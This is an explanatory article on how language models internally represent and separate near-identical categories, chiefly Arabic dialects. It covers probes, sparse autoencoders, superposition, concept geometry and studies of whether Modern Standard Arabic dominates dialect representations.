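# How language models separate near-identical concepts such as closely related dialects

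## Near-identical categories and the tools for reading a model's internals

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this well, it has to distinguish many categories. Egyptian and Levantine Arabic are much harder to tell apart than French and Japanese because they share a script, most of their grammar and much everyday vocabulary, and people use them in the same kinds of conversation. Near-identical categories are ones like these, which share most of their properties and contexts. Researchers study them through the text a model produces and the numbers it computes along the way, where they hope to find how the model stores the distinction.

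Arabic supplies most of the evidence. It has one formal written standard, Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), which dominates the text that models learn from, and dozens of spoken dialects that people now also write online. "Variety" here means any of these, standard or dialect. Elshabrawy, Kaing and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Hurts*, give the question "How much does the breakfast cost?" in five varieties, here in Latin transliteration:

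| Variety | Sentence |
|---|---|
| MSA | kam taklifaT al-'ifTar? |
| Egyptian | bkam al-fiTar? |
| Levantine | 'addi Haq al-tarwiqa? |
| Gulf | bkam al-riyooq? |
| Maghrebi | bqaddash fuToor al-SabaaH? |

All five sentences open with a word for "how much" and then name the breakfast. Egyptian and Gulf add a prefix to the MSA question word *kam*, while Levantine and Maghrebi use related forms of another word. Only MSA and Levantine have a separate word for the cost. The words for "breakfast" in MSA, Egyptian and Maghrebi share a root, which Levantine and Gulf do not use. The Egyptian and Gulf sentences differ only in the word for "breakfast".

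The same problem arises outside dialects. "Slim" and "skinny" both mean thin and fit many of the same sentences, but "slim" is usually a compliment and "skinny" often isn't, and we say "slim chance" but not "skinny chance". George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush were both Republican presidents who went to war with Iraq, but only the son was governor of Texas. For any such pair, three questions need separate answers: whether the distinction is present inside the model, whether the model uses it, and what goes wrong in the output when it doesn't.

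### From tokens to directions

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Elshabrawy and colleagues point out that the usual tokenizers, which learn mostly from high-resource text, split dialect words badly, which puts dialect sentences at a disadvantage from the start. The model then assigns each token a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and revises it in successive layers. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state at that layer.

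A layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Neither replaces the vector that comes in. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and changing model internals, write a layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

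x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Every layer reads from and adds to this running vector, which is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, a late hidden state is the sum of all earlier contributions, and it makes sense to ask what each one did.

The smallest unit that researchers usually examine is the MLP neuron. Each neuron has input weights and output weights. It compares the input weights with the incoming vector to get a single number, its activation, then adds the output weights to the residual stream in proportion to that number. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things because models store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it makes dialects harder to study than they would be if, for example, one neuron fired only for Egyptian Arabic.

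A direction is a line through activation space (the space of all possible hidden states) along which one property varies. It may involve thousands of neurons. Multiplying a hidden state h and a direction d entry by entry, then adding up the products, gives the position of h along d. If d runs from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) to Egyptian, a higher total means a more Egyptian hidden state.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

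A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for such directions with the help of labels. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, it is

ŷ = softmax(Wh)

where h is the hidden state, W holds one row of learned weights per category, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Suppose someone wants to know whether layer 12 separates Egyptian from Levantine. They run labelled sentences through the model without changing it and record at layer 12 either the last token's hidden state or the average over all tokens. They train the probe on most of the sentences and test it on the rest. Accuracy well above chance means that the information is there, in a form a linear classifier can read.

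The separability of two categories is how well a given method can tell their hidden states apart, so a claim about separability should always name the method. A probe is trained with labels and can pick out a single faint direction that distinguishes two dialects. A clustering algorithm has no labels and groups hidden states by their largest differences, which may have nothing to do with dialect. The same two dialects can therefore be separable with a probe but not with clustering.

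A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also works without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The encoder computes how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the hidden state:

encoder: a = σ(xE + b)

decoder: x̂ = aD + c

Here E, D, b and c are learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function, in many versions one that sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

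‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity term, penalises the total activation so that the network learns to use few active entries, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A latent is one entry together with its direction (a row of D) and its activation. Zhang and colleagues give the usual dictionary size as 16 to 128 times the length of the hidden state, so a vector of 4,000 numbers would get between 64,000 and 512,000 latents. A dictionary that large might have separate latents for Egyptian and Levantine, but in practice it can merge or split close concepts.

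Steering changes the activations while the model generates text, without any retraining. The standard recipe, which *SLAM* (2026) takes from work on "contrastive activation addition", starts from two contrasting sets of texts, A and B, and subtracts their average hidden states:

v = mean(h over A) − mean(h over B)

The result v is a steering vector. Adding a multiple of it to the residual stream pushes the model towards A. If A is a set of Egyptian sentences and B is the same sentences in MSA, this should make the output more Egyptian, but v also includes any other differences between the two sets.

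### Information that is present and information that the model uses

A probe can show that a distinction is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. The probe is a separately trained network and may pick up information that no later layer uses. To show that the model uses the distinction, researchers have to intervene by changing something inside the model, holding the rest fixed, and measuring the effect on the output. Ablation removes a component or direction, while patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different input. Zhang and colleagues compare these methods and rate the causal strength of probing as weak and that of direct intervention as strong, but they warn that interventions are resource-intensive and can produce artefacts.

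The difference between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses is easiest to see in a toy problem. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. A probe could also estimate a separate property, how deeply the brackets nest, and on the harder versions of the task its estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Removing the directions the probe had found from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on distant bracket pairs at all. Cutting the one attention link back to the open bracket reduced accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while cutting a random link lowered it by 0.014.

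"Present but unused" is still a little too strong for this case, because further interventions by Sharma and colleagues indicated that the attention block uses the same directions to compute which positions to attend to. Their models were tiny, but the gap between what a model encodes and what it uses also appears in models of ordinary size. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined how four models encode the relation between a concept and its parent category, and a linear method could recover the relation in all four. The directions it found also had a fair amount of control over word predictions in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, but often had little in Qwen3 14B. Whether a model uses such directions therefore has to be tested separately for each model.

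*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the general point to amnesic probing, a technique that Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. They deleted the information a probe had identified, measured the model's behaviour afterwards, and found that a probe's accuracy on a property does not necessarily show how much the property matters for the task.

Different interventions also support different conclusions. If ablating a direction damages the output, the output depended on something encoded along that direction. If the output doesn't change, the model may not use the direction, or it may encode the same information elsewhere as well. A steering vector that turns MSA output into Egyptian shows that the direction can control the dialect, but not that the model relies on it without steering.

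A model's output doesn't directly show how it processes a dialect internally. For example, models often answer in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) when the user writes in dialect. They may be converting the dialect into MSA internally, which would be a case of representational dominance, where a model processes one variety through its internal representation of another. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis that needs its own test, because the large share of MSA in the training data or the way the model picks its words could produce the same habit.

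### Why dialect labels set a ceiling

Nearly all of these methods use labels to check their results, and dialect labels are less reliable than they look. Datasets normally assign each sentence to one dialect, but many written sentences belong to several. For example, speakers from Algeria, Egypt, Jordan, Palestine, Sudan, Syria, Tunisia and Yemen all accept a sentence meaning "Make sure to count me in with you" as something a compatriot might write (Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues, 2026, *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification*).

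Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, worked out what this does to accuracy. When a sentence is valid in two dialects and carries one of them as its label, even a perfect classifier can only guess which of the two the dataset happened to choose, and will be right half the time. With three valid dialects it will be right a third of the time. If Pₙ is the percentage of sentences valid in exactly n dialects, then

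maximum expected accuracy = P₁ + P₂/2 + P₃/3 + …

So if 40% of the sentences are valid in two dialects and the rest in one, the ceiling is 80%.

Two years later, Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025) measured the overlap in *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*. Thirty-three people, three from each of 11 countries, judged 978 dialectal tweets. Each person said whether a speaker of one of their own country's dialects could have written the tweet, and a tweet counted as valid in a country if the majority of its judges said yes. With the countries grouped into five regions, 56% of the tweets were valid in more than one region and about 12% in all five. Only about a quarter were valid in a single country. For the regional labels, the formula gives a ceiling of 63.06%. The ceiling must be lower at country level, because it would be just under 63% even if every remaining tweet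 fitted exactly two countries, and many fit more.

These figures assume that each valid dialect is equally likely to be the label. When one label is more common, a classifier can do better by favouring it, and researchers have reported accuracies above 63% on other datasets. Keleg and colleagues suspect that some of these scores are inflated because the test sets are unbalanced or the test sentences come from the same source as the training sentences.

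A sentence's length is a weak guide to how many dialects it could belong to. In the same data, the correlation between a tweet's length and the number of countries where it is valid was only −0.28, and many tweets of 16 to 25 words were still valid in several countries. How far annotators judged a sentence to depart from MSA was a better guide (−0.52). Lists of distinctive dialect words are also unreliable. One published list of Egyptian words matched 60 of the tweets, of which 36 were valid in Egyptian and only 21 in Egyptian alone. One of the listed words means "someone" in Egypt but "limit" in MSA, and speakers elsewhere use it in the second sense.

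Much of what looks like model error is therefore label error. Keleg and Magdy trained a classifier that agreed with the labels of a standard test set about half the time. They then showed native speakers of seven dialects 490 sentences that the classifier had assigned to the speakers' own dialects, contradicting the labels. The speakers agreed with the classifier in roughly 66% of cases. Letting a sentence carry several labels makes the scoring fairer, but the task remains hard. The best system of Mekky and colleagues reaches a macro F1 (a score that balances missed labels against false ones, averaged over dialects) of 0.69 out of 1, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier system.

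The same caution applies when probing hidden states. If a probe confuses Jordanian with Palestinian sentences, the model may have lost the distinction, or the sentences may not have contained any cues to tell the dialects apart.

### The MADAR corpus

Much of the work on dialects inside models relies on one dataset, which Bouamor, Habash and colleagues (2018) presented in *The MADAR Arabic Dialect Corpus and Lexicon*. They took 2,000 sentences from a collection of tourist phrases, 6.5 words long on average, and had native speakers translate each into the dialects of 25 cities from Rabat to Muscat. A Modern Standard Arabic version already existed. The translators worked from English or French because, in an earlier corpus, translating from Egyptian sentences had biased the other dialects towards Egyptian wording. A further 10,000 sentences cover only Beirut, Cairo, Doha, Rabat and Tunis.

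The MADAR corpus is useful because it is parallel. Every variety expresses the same 2,000 meanings, so any difference between the average hidden states for Cairo and Beirut has to come from the wording rather than the topic. In a collection of tweets, the Egyptian ones might be mostly about football and the Syrian ones about the war, and a probe could score well by detecting the topic instead of the dialect.

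The wording varies more than the term "near-identical" suggests. Bouamor and colleagues found that the vocabularies of two cities overlap by 26.3% on average, ranging from 12.6% for Sfax and Alexandria to 54.4% for Amman and Jerusalem. Some of the difference must come from spelling, because the dialects have no standard orthography and the translators received no spelling rules. Other translations are identical, such as those of "This room is too small", which match letter for letter between Amman and Jerusalem, and between Rabat and Fes. Counting only exact matches between countries, Keleg and Magdy estimated the maximum accuracy for the 25-city data at 93.9%. The true maximum is lower, because a sentence can also be valid in a dialect whose translator phrased it differently.

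MADAR has two weaknesses that affect any work built on it. It covers a single domain, and phrases for hotels and stations reveal little about how a dialect works in an argument or a joke. It also has few writers per dialect, which Sallouh and colleagues note could make the varieties look somewhat more separable than they are. Under the translation guidelines, each translator had to spell consistently but could choose the spellings, so a probe for "Cairo" may partly be detecting one person's habits. Keleg and colleagues add that translators may have put in extra dialect markers to set their version apart from MSA. Testing a probe on writers it has not seen would help to separate dialect from personal habit, but the small number of writers per city limits such tests.

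## Why similar concepts get similar vectors, and when they can still be told apart

Superposition means that a model's feature directions overlap, but it doesn't determine which ones overlap most. The standard account, from 2022, predicts that the vectors for Egyptian and Levantine Arabic overlap about as little as those for Egyptian Arabic and chess. Newer work on correlated features predicts that related concepts have similar vectors, and this fits real models better.

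### Overlap as noise

The usual measure of overlap between two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A space with n dimensions can hold only n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal ones grows exponentially with n. In the standard account of superposition, models use these almost orthogonal directions to represent more features than they have dimensions.

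Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in a tiny network. Its input x is a list of n artificial features, each of them zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction wᵢ that stores feature i, b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In one experiment, the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

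Overlap has a cost, because an active feature also changes the estimates of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. For a version of the network without the ReLU, they write the training loss as roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Storing more features reduces the first sum, but once the dimensions run out it increases the second, and the trade is never worthwhile. The ReLU changes this. If only one feature is active, negative interference costs nothing because the ReLU removes it, and a negative bias lets it remove small positive interference too. Sparse features are rarely active together, so the network can afford to store many more of them.

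The network may still leave some features out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same network with equally important features and distinguishes full representation, where every feature has a direction, from partial representation, where some features have overlapping directions and others have none. A model could therefore fail to represent a fine distinction between two dialects.

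In the basic version of this account, the features are independent, so the best arrangement keeps their directions as far apart as possible, and related concepts end up no closer than unrelated ones. In real language models, however, researchers have found related features in clusters and the months of the year in a circle. Elhage and colleagues had warned that the neat geometry of their toy model might be partly peculiar to it.

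### Overlap that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, explain the clusters and circles by letting the features be correlated, as they are in real text. In the same kind of network, the estimate of feature i is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal from the feature itself, and the sum is the interference from all the others. If the features are independent, the interference is noise unrelated to fᵢ. But "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur in the same texts. If their directions overlap, the presence of "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", usually toward its true value.

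The effect is clearest in the idealised case where the features are so strongly correlated that the data vary along only m independent directions, the most the network can represent. A network without the ReLU can then reconstruct its input perfectly, and the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ, the part of fᵢ that the feature's own signal does not supply. If ‖wᵢ‖² is 0.3, the word supplies 30% of its own estimate and the words around it supply the other 70%.

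This solution also needs smaller weights. Its squared weights sum to m, whereas a network that filters out interference needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature it stores, so the squared weights in that network sum to roughly the number of features. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours overlap between correlated features. Real text only approximates the ideal case, so the ReLU still has to suppress false positives, such as an estimate for "Christmas" in a text that mentions December for some other reason.

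To test this on real text, Prieto and colleagues took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after discarding function words. They merged every 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into one sample, which gave about 1.6 million training samples. Each sample was represented as a list of 10,000 ones and zeros marking whether each word occurred, ignoring order and frequency. The network had to compress each list and then rebuild it. The advantage is that the true features are known, because they are the words themselves.

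With only 200 numbers to store each sample, the network clustered words by meaning. The science words formed smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 numbers but came back when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 numbers, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. This matches the data, in which January shares more texts with December and February than with August. "Christmas" lay in the direction of December. When all twelve months occurred in a sample, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out.

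How well the network reconstructs a word can depend heavily on context. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real samples, where the band members' surnames often appeared too, the network explained more than half of the variation in whether "Beatles" was present. Context improved the estimate in 81% of the samples that contained the word.

A vector can therefore be in the right region and still represent its word poorly. Words that the network reconstructed badly, with less than 30% of their variation explained, still landed in the right clusters. If language models behave similarly, a rare dialect's hidden states could lie among those of other Arabic dialects while containing little about which dialect it is. Frequency probably matters too. As Prieto and colleagues enlarged their network, the months became nearly orthogonal while the rarer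 Roman numerals still overlapped. Frequency also affects what a linear probe can find. In a network with 800 numbers, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the researchers' standard, but another 4,073 required a non-linear one.

Near-identical categories seldom occur together, since a text is usually in one dialect and a writer who has chosen "slim" has less need for "skinny". They can still get similar vectors, because compression brings together words that share neighbours as well as words that occur together. If two words have the same neighbours, the data vary little along the direction that separates them, and a network with limited capacity loses little by dropping that direction.

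Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a similar result for word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector based on the words found near it. They assume that words co-occur less the further apart they are in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from general to specific. The strongest direction that splits the tree's branches then separates the broadest groups, such as plants and animals. Weaker ones separate birds from fish, and still weaker ones separate "daisy" from "poppy". For two words at the bottom of the same branch, the variation along the direction that separates them is

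f(0) − f(2)

where f(k) is the normalised co-occurrence of words k steps apart in the tree, and siblings are two steps apart. The closer f(2) comes to f(0), the weaker this direction is. Because word2vec keeps only the strongest directions, the finest distinctions are the first to go.

Nava and Wyart found the predicted pattern in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, where it was far stronger than in a control with shuffled words. Their theory doesn't cover how a transformer learns or uses context to interpret an ambiguous word. The bag-of-words experiment has a similar limit. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to recall which words had already appeared, a task that again rewards learning which words occur together.

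Vectors can also be similar because of what the network has to compute. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the compass direction from one American city to another. No two cities were correlated in its data, yet its city vectors contained a map. A linear probe trained on some of the cities could predict the coordinates of the rest almost perfectly. Removing the coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%, while keeping only those directions left it at 93%. Two dialects could therefore have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts or because they are close on some scale the model finds useful, and we can't tell which from the distance between the vectors.

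### What sibling categories share

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reach a similar picture by asking what a concept's vector should do to the output. They study only the model's last step, which compares the final hidden state with one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. In their definition, a vector represents "animal" if adding it to the hidden state makes animal words more likely without changing anything else, including the odds of a mammal against a bird. They prove that, if such vectors exist,

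ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(bird) − ℓ(animal)

where ℓ stands for a concept's vector and ⊥ means "is orthogonal to". The vector for "bird" is thus the whole vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it, and the same holds for "mammal". If the shared part has length a, and the siblings' own parts have length s and are orthogonal to each other, the siblings' cosine similarity is a²/(a² + s²). This approaches 1 as the shared part comes to dominate.

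Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet. Sibling categories did have similar vectors, and the similarity disappeared when they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens. Adding the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by an average of only −0.06. Individual reptile–mammal word pairs did shift, in both directions (the standard deviation was 1.22). The noun results were largely the same in Llama 3 8B.

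*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the importance of the right angles. It reports that Park and colleagues' code produces similar geometry when applied to categories of random words or to output vectors from an untrained model. The post attributes this to the whitening step, which rescales the output vectors to remove correlations between their dimensions, and to the high dimension of the space. In Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions, two random vectors are typically almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

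A meaningless hierarchy can produce right angles. Suppose three words have orthogonal vectors of length 1, the parent is the average of those vectors, and the child is one of them. The dot product of child and parent is 1/3, and so is the dot product of the parent with itself. The difference between child and parent is therefore orthogonal to the parent, whatever the three words mean.

Park replied that the original experiments had lacked baselines, and pointed to new ones. Shuffled output vectors did produce right angles when every word in the child category also counted towards the parent. When the researchers estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, the right angles disappeared for shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. The right angles also disappeared when a random category replaced the parent. The post had presented "joy" and "sadness" as opposites that looked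 orthogonal, but did not include an estimated vector for "joy". Using one, Park found a cosine similarity of 0.22 between the two concepts.

These controls make it unlikely that whitening and high dimension alone produce the hierarchy, but they don't show that the hierarchy helps the model. Nava and Wyart built vectors from their co-occurrence model alone and found nearly the same right angles between parents and children, so the pattern could reflect which words occur together. The pattern also depends on the choice of inner product, since the right angles disappeared when Park and colleagues left out the whitening.

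The whitening method has two limits that matter for dialects. It works only at the final layer, while researchers often probe the middle ones. It also needs categories made of single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* points out that this excludes even "Babe Ruth" as an example of a baseball player. A dialect is spread over whole sentences. We can reasonably expect Egyptian and Levantine to share a large "Arabic" component, but Park and colleagues' results don't establish it.

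### A worked example: similarity, noise and averaging

A large shared component doesn't prevent a probe from separating two categories. The numbers below are an illustration, not measurements from a model. Let the average hidden states of two dialects be c + d and c − d, where c is what they share, d is what separates them, and c and d are orthogonal. If c has length 10 and d has length 1, then

cosine similarity = (10² − 1²) / (10² + 1²) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

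Individual hidden states scatter around these averages because of topic, sentence position and much else. Suppose the scatter along d follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and both dialects are equally common. Along d, one dialect is centred on +1 and the other on −1, so a linear probe does best with its threshold at 0. It makes a mistake whenever the scatter carries a hidden state across that threshold:

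error rate = Φ(−1/s)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The probe is wrong about 2.3% of the time when s = 0.5 and about 31% of the time when s = 2, compared with 50% for guessing. The cosine similarity is 0.98 in both cases, so it can't measure whether the dialects are separable. It also depends on the choice of origin. Subtracting c from every hidden state changes the similarity of the two averages from 0.98 to −1 without affecting the probe.

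If the hidden states also varied by topic along another direction, with a standard deviation of 5, a clustering algorithm would probably group them by topic, even where the probe is accurate.

Averaging over the tokens in a sentence can make a weak signal easier to detect. With s = 2, a probe on single tokens is wrong 31% of the time. If the noise in 16 tokens is independent, averaging them divides its standard deviation by √16, from 2 to 0.5, and the error falls back to 2.3%. But tokens in one sentence share a topic and a writer, so their noise is unlikely to be fully independent. If the correlation between any two tokens' noise is 0.2, the standard deviation of the average is 1 and the error is about 16%. With that correlation, averaging more tokens can't reduce the error below about 13%.

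Averaging can also make dialects harder to tell apart. The Egyptian and Gulf versions of "How much does the breakfast cost?" differ in a single word. Suppose that only one of 16 tokens carries the dialect signal, that the other 15 are centred on zero for both dialects, and that the noise is independent with s = 0.5. A probe on the marked token is wrong 2.3% of the time. Averaging divides the signal by 16 but the noise only by 4, so the error rises to 31%. A study that probes single tokens and one that probes sentence averages can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either being wrong.

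All of these cases rely on the assumption that a single flat boundary can separate the categories. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points to evidence that some concepts need a curved boundary and that others, such as the days of the week, occupy several dimensions. If three dialects lie at −1, 0 and +1 along one line, a binary linear probe can't pick out the middle one, because that takes two thresholds.

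Sparse autoencoders also fail to separate some concepts, in ways that depend on their type. Hindupur and colleagues show that in two common types, ReLU and JumpReLU, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't isolate the middle dialect either. A third type, TopK, separates concepts by the angle between them, measured from the origin. The two averages in the worked example are only about 11 degrees apart, even when a probe along d would separate the two concepts almost every time.

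## Clustering and probing studies of dialects

Sallouh and colleagues tested whether Modern Standard Arabic has representational dominance over the Arabic dialects. They found that some dialects overlap heavily in clustering, but a linear probe can still partly tell them apart.

### Twenty-six Arabic varieties in five models

Sallouh and colleagues studied Modern Standard Arabic and the 25 city dialects of the MADAR corpus. They ran 400 parallel sentences per variety through two multilingual models, mGPT and BLOOM, and 100 per variety through Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ArabianGPT, which was trained mostly on Arabic text. At each layer they recorded one hidden state per word, averaging the hidden states of the fragments when the tokenizer had split a word. They then grouped the hidden states into clusters and checked how well the clusters matched the dialects.

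Their measure of the match is normalised mutual information (NMI). A common version is

NMI = 2 I(D; K) / (H(D) + H(K))

where D is the dialect of a word and K is its cluster. The entropy H measures uncertainty, and the mutual information I(D; K) is the amount by which knowing the cluster reduces the uncertainty about the dialect. NMI is 1 if the clusters match the dialects perfectly and 0 if the two are unrelated.

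The average NMI was about 0.1 for mGPT and 0.2 for BLOOM. With 26 clusters of equal size, an NMI of 0.1 means that knowing a word's cluster helps about as much as narrowing 26 candidate dialects down to 19, and an NMI of 0.2 is like narrowing them down to 14. Distinct languages scored substantially higher with the same method. The true gap may be larger, because the dialects' NMI generally rose with the number of hidden-state dimensions, and the researchers kept at least 200 dimensions for the dialects but set the minimum at four or five for the languages.

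The clusters contained some information about dialect. Each dialect's own cluster still stood out, and the worst confusions were between neighbours such as Rabat and Fes, or Tunis and Sfax. Some dialects were easier to tell apart than their similar vocabularies would suggest, so shared words can't fully explain the confusions.

The linear probe confirmed that the models' layers contain information about which variety a word belongs to. After training on 80% of the words, the probe predicted the variety of the rest. Its accuracy ranged across layers from 19 to 25% in BLOOM and from 14 to 21% in mGPT, compared with 3.8% for guessing. Accuracy was lowest in the middle layers, where the clustering was also worst.

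No probe could get close to 100% accuracy on this task. The models process text from left to right, so a word's hidden state depends only on that word and the ones before it. The Egyptian and Gulf versions of "How much does the breakfast cost?" both begin with *bkam*, so its hidden state is identical in both, and a probe can't use it to tell the dialects apart.

The layers where the dialects are most separable differ between models. In Llama, separability is fairly stable across the middle and later layers. In Qwen, it drops sharply in the early layers and recovers a little towards the end. In ArabianGPT, which was trained mostly on Arabic, the dialects stay separable until the later layers, where separability collapses. Training mostly on Arabic evidently doesn't guarantee well-separated dialects, but one such model isn't enough to tell whether that training causes the late collapse.

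Sallouh and colleagues call their findings exploratory. The samples are moderate or small, the probe covered only BLOOM and mGPT, and the MADAR data cover a narrow domain and come from a small number of writers.

### Testing whether MSA dominates

Dialects from Cairo and Beirut would be hard to tell apart if a model converted both into Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), but also if they were similar to each other. To show that MSA dominates, a study must find that hidden states from many dialects resemble MSA more than they resemble their own dialect. Sallouh and colleagues tested for this by adapting a method that Shani and Basirat developed for distinct languages (*Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, 2025).

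The method models the hidden states as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds and computes the probability p(v | x) that a hidden state x belongs to variety v. A likelihood ratio then compares the word's true dialect d with one competitor c:

Λ(x, c) = p(d | x) / p(c | x)

If Λ is below 1, the competitor is the better match. This was true of about 30% of word-competitor pairs, and the share changed little from layer to layer. We would expect about 50% if the hidden states contained no information about dialect. For distinct languages, the share peaks in the middle layers, but the dialects showed no such peak.

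The second measure, the dominance score, looks for a variety that attracts words from all the others:

dominance(v) = average of p(v | x) over all words x from other varieties

If the probabilities are spread evenly, each of the 26 varieties scores 1/26, about 0.038. MSA should score well above that if the models route dialects through it. In mGPT and BLOOM, the scores stayed close to 0.038 in every layer, and the other three models showed no strong dominance either. Sallouh and colleagues conclude that the dialects overlap densely but that MSA is just one variety among many.

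The conclusion stayed the same after removing function words and punctuation (about 21.5% of the corpus), cutting the first 20%, 40% or 60% of every sentence, and changing the number of dimensions. The last check matters because *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), which includes a version of this dominance measure, traces failures of such methods to anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to bunch along a few directions.

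These results make strong dominance unlikely in the five models, but they are less informative about weak dominance. For the likelihood ratio, Sallouh and colleagues matched each word with the word at the same position in the other dialect's sentence, which isn't always its counterpart. In the breakfast question, the second word is "breakfast" in Egyptian but "cost" in Levantine. They argue that the likelihood ratio's peak for distinct languages proves the method can detect alignment with another variety. But the dominance score showed only weak dominance even among distinct languages, so we don't know how high that score would be in a model that routed one variety through another.

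Dominance can also be defined in more than one way. Researchers can check which language's cluster an intermediate hidden state resembles, or they can convert the state into word predictions and check which language the words belong to. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares the two approaches on the same hidden states and argues that they measure different aspects of those states. A hidden state can lie near one language's cluster without decoding into that language. So a sentence in Cairo Arabic could keep its own position in activation space while the model's intermediate predictions were MSA words.

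If the models don't route dialects through MSA, something else must explain why they so often answer in MSA. Sallouh and colleagues suggest MSA's large share of the training data, its standardised spelling, or preferences from later training, but they didn't test these explanations. Overlap between dialect and MSA representations could still harm dialect output even if MSA doesn't dominate, since Elshabrawy and colleagues improved that output by moving the dialects' representations away from MSA's.

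### Similarity by layer in English dialects

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) measures how similarly language models represent standard and dialect English at every layer. It covers nine models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. One dataset pairs tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with human rewrites in standard English. The other pairs standard English with AAVE, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean versions generated by rules. Yang averaged the hidden states over each text and computed the cosine similarity between the averages for each pair. For comparison, Yang did the same with translations into six languages and with character noise, such as randomly dropping 15% of the characters.

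In all the curves, similarity was low at the embedding layer, where the model first turns tokens into vectors, rose quickly in the middle layers and fell again near the output. This shared shape is the main sense in which Yang finds that dialect looks like noise. But the curves differed in height, and at the final layer dialect texts were closer to standard English than 10 of the 11 comparison texts were. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found something similar for British and American English. Averaged over ten models, matched versions had a similarity of 0.902 at the embedding layer, compared with 0.824 for text with altered characters, and the gap was clearest at the final layer.

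AAVE and character noise did have similar effects on another measure, the models' uncertainty about the next token. AAVE input raised this uncertainty by 0.29 nats (a unit of information), and character noise raised it by 0.22 on average. Translations hardly changed it.

A similarity curve can show where in the network two versions of a text converge. But if translations and typing errors produce the same rise and fall in similarity, the curve's shape reflects how these models process text in general and is weak evidence about dialect.

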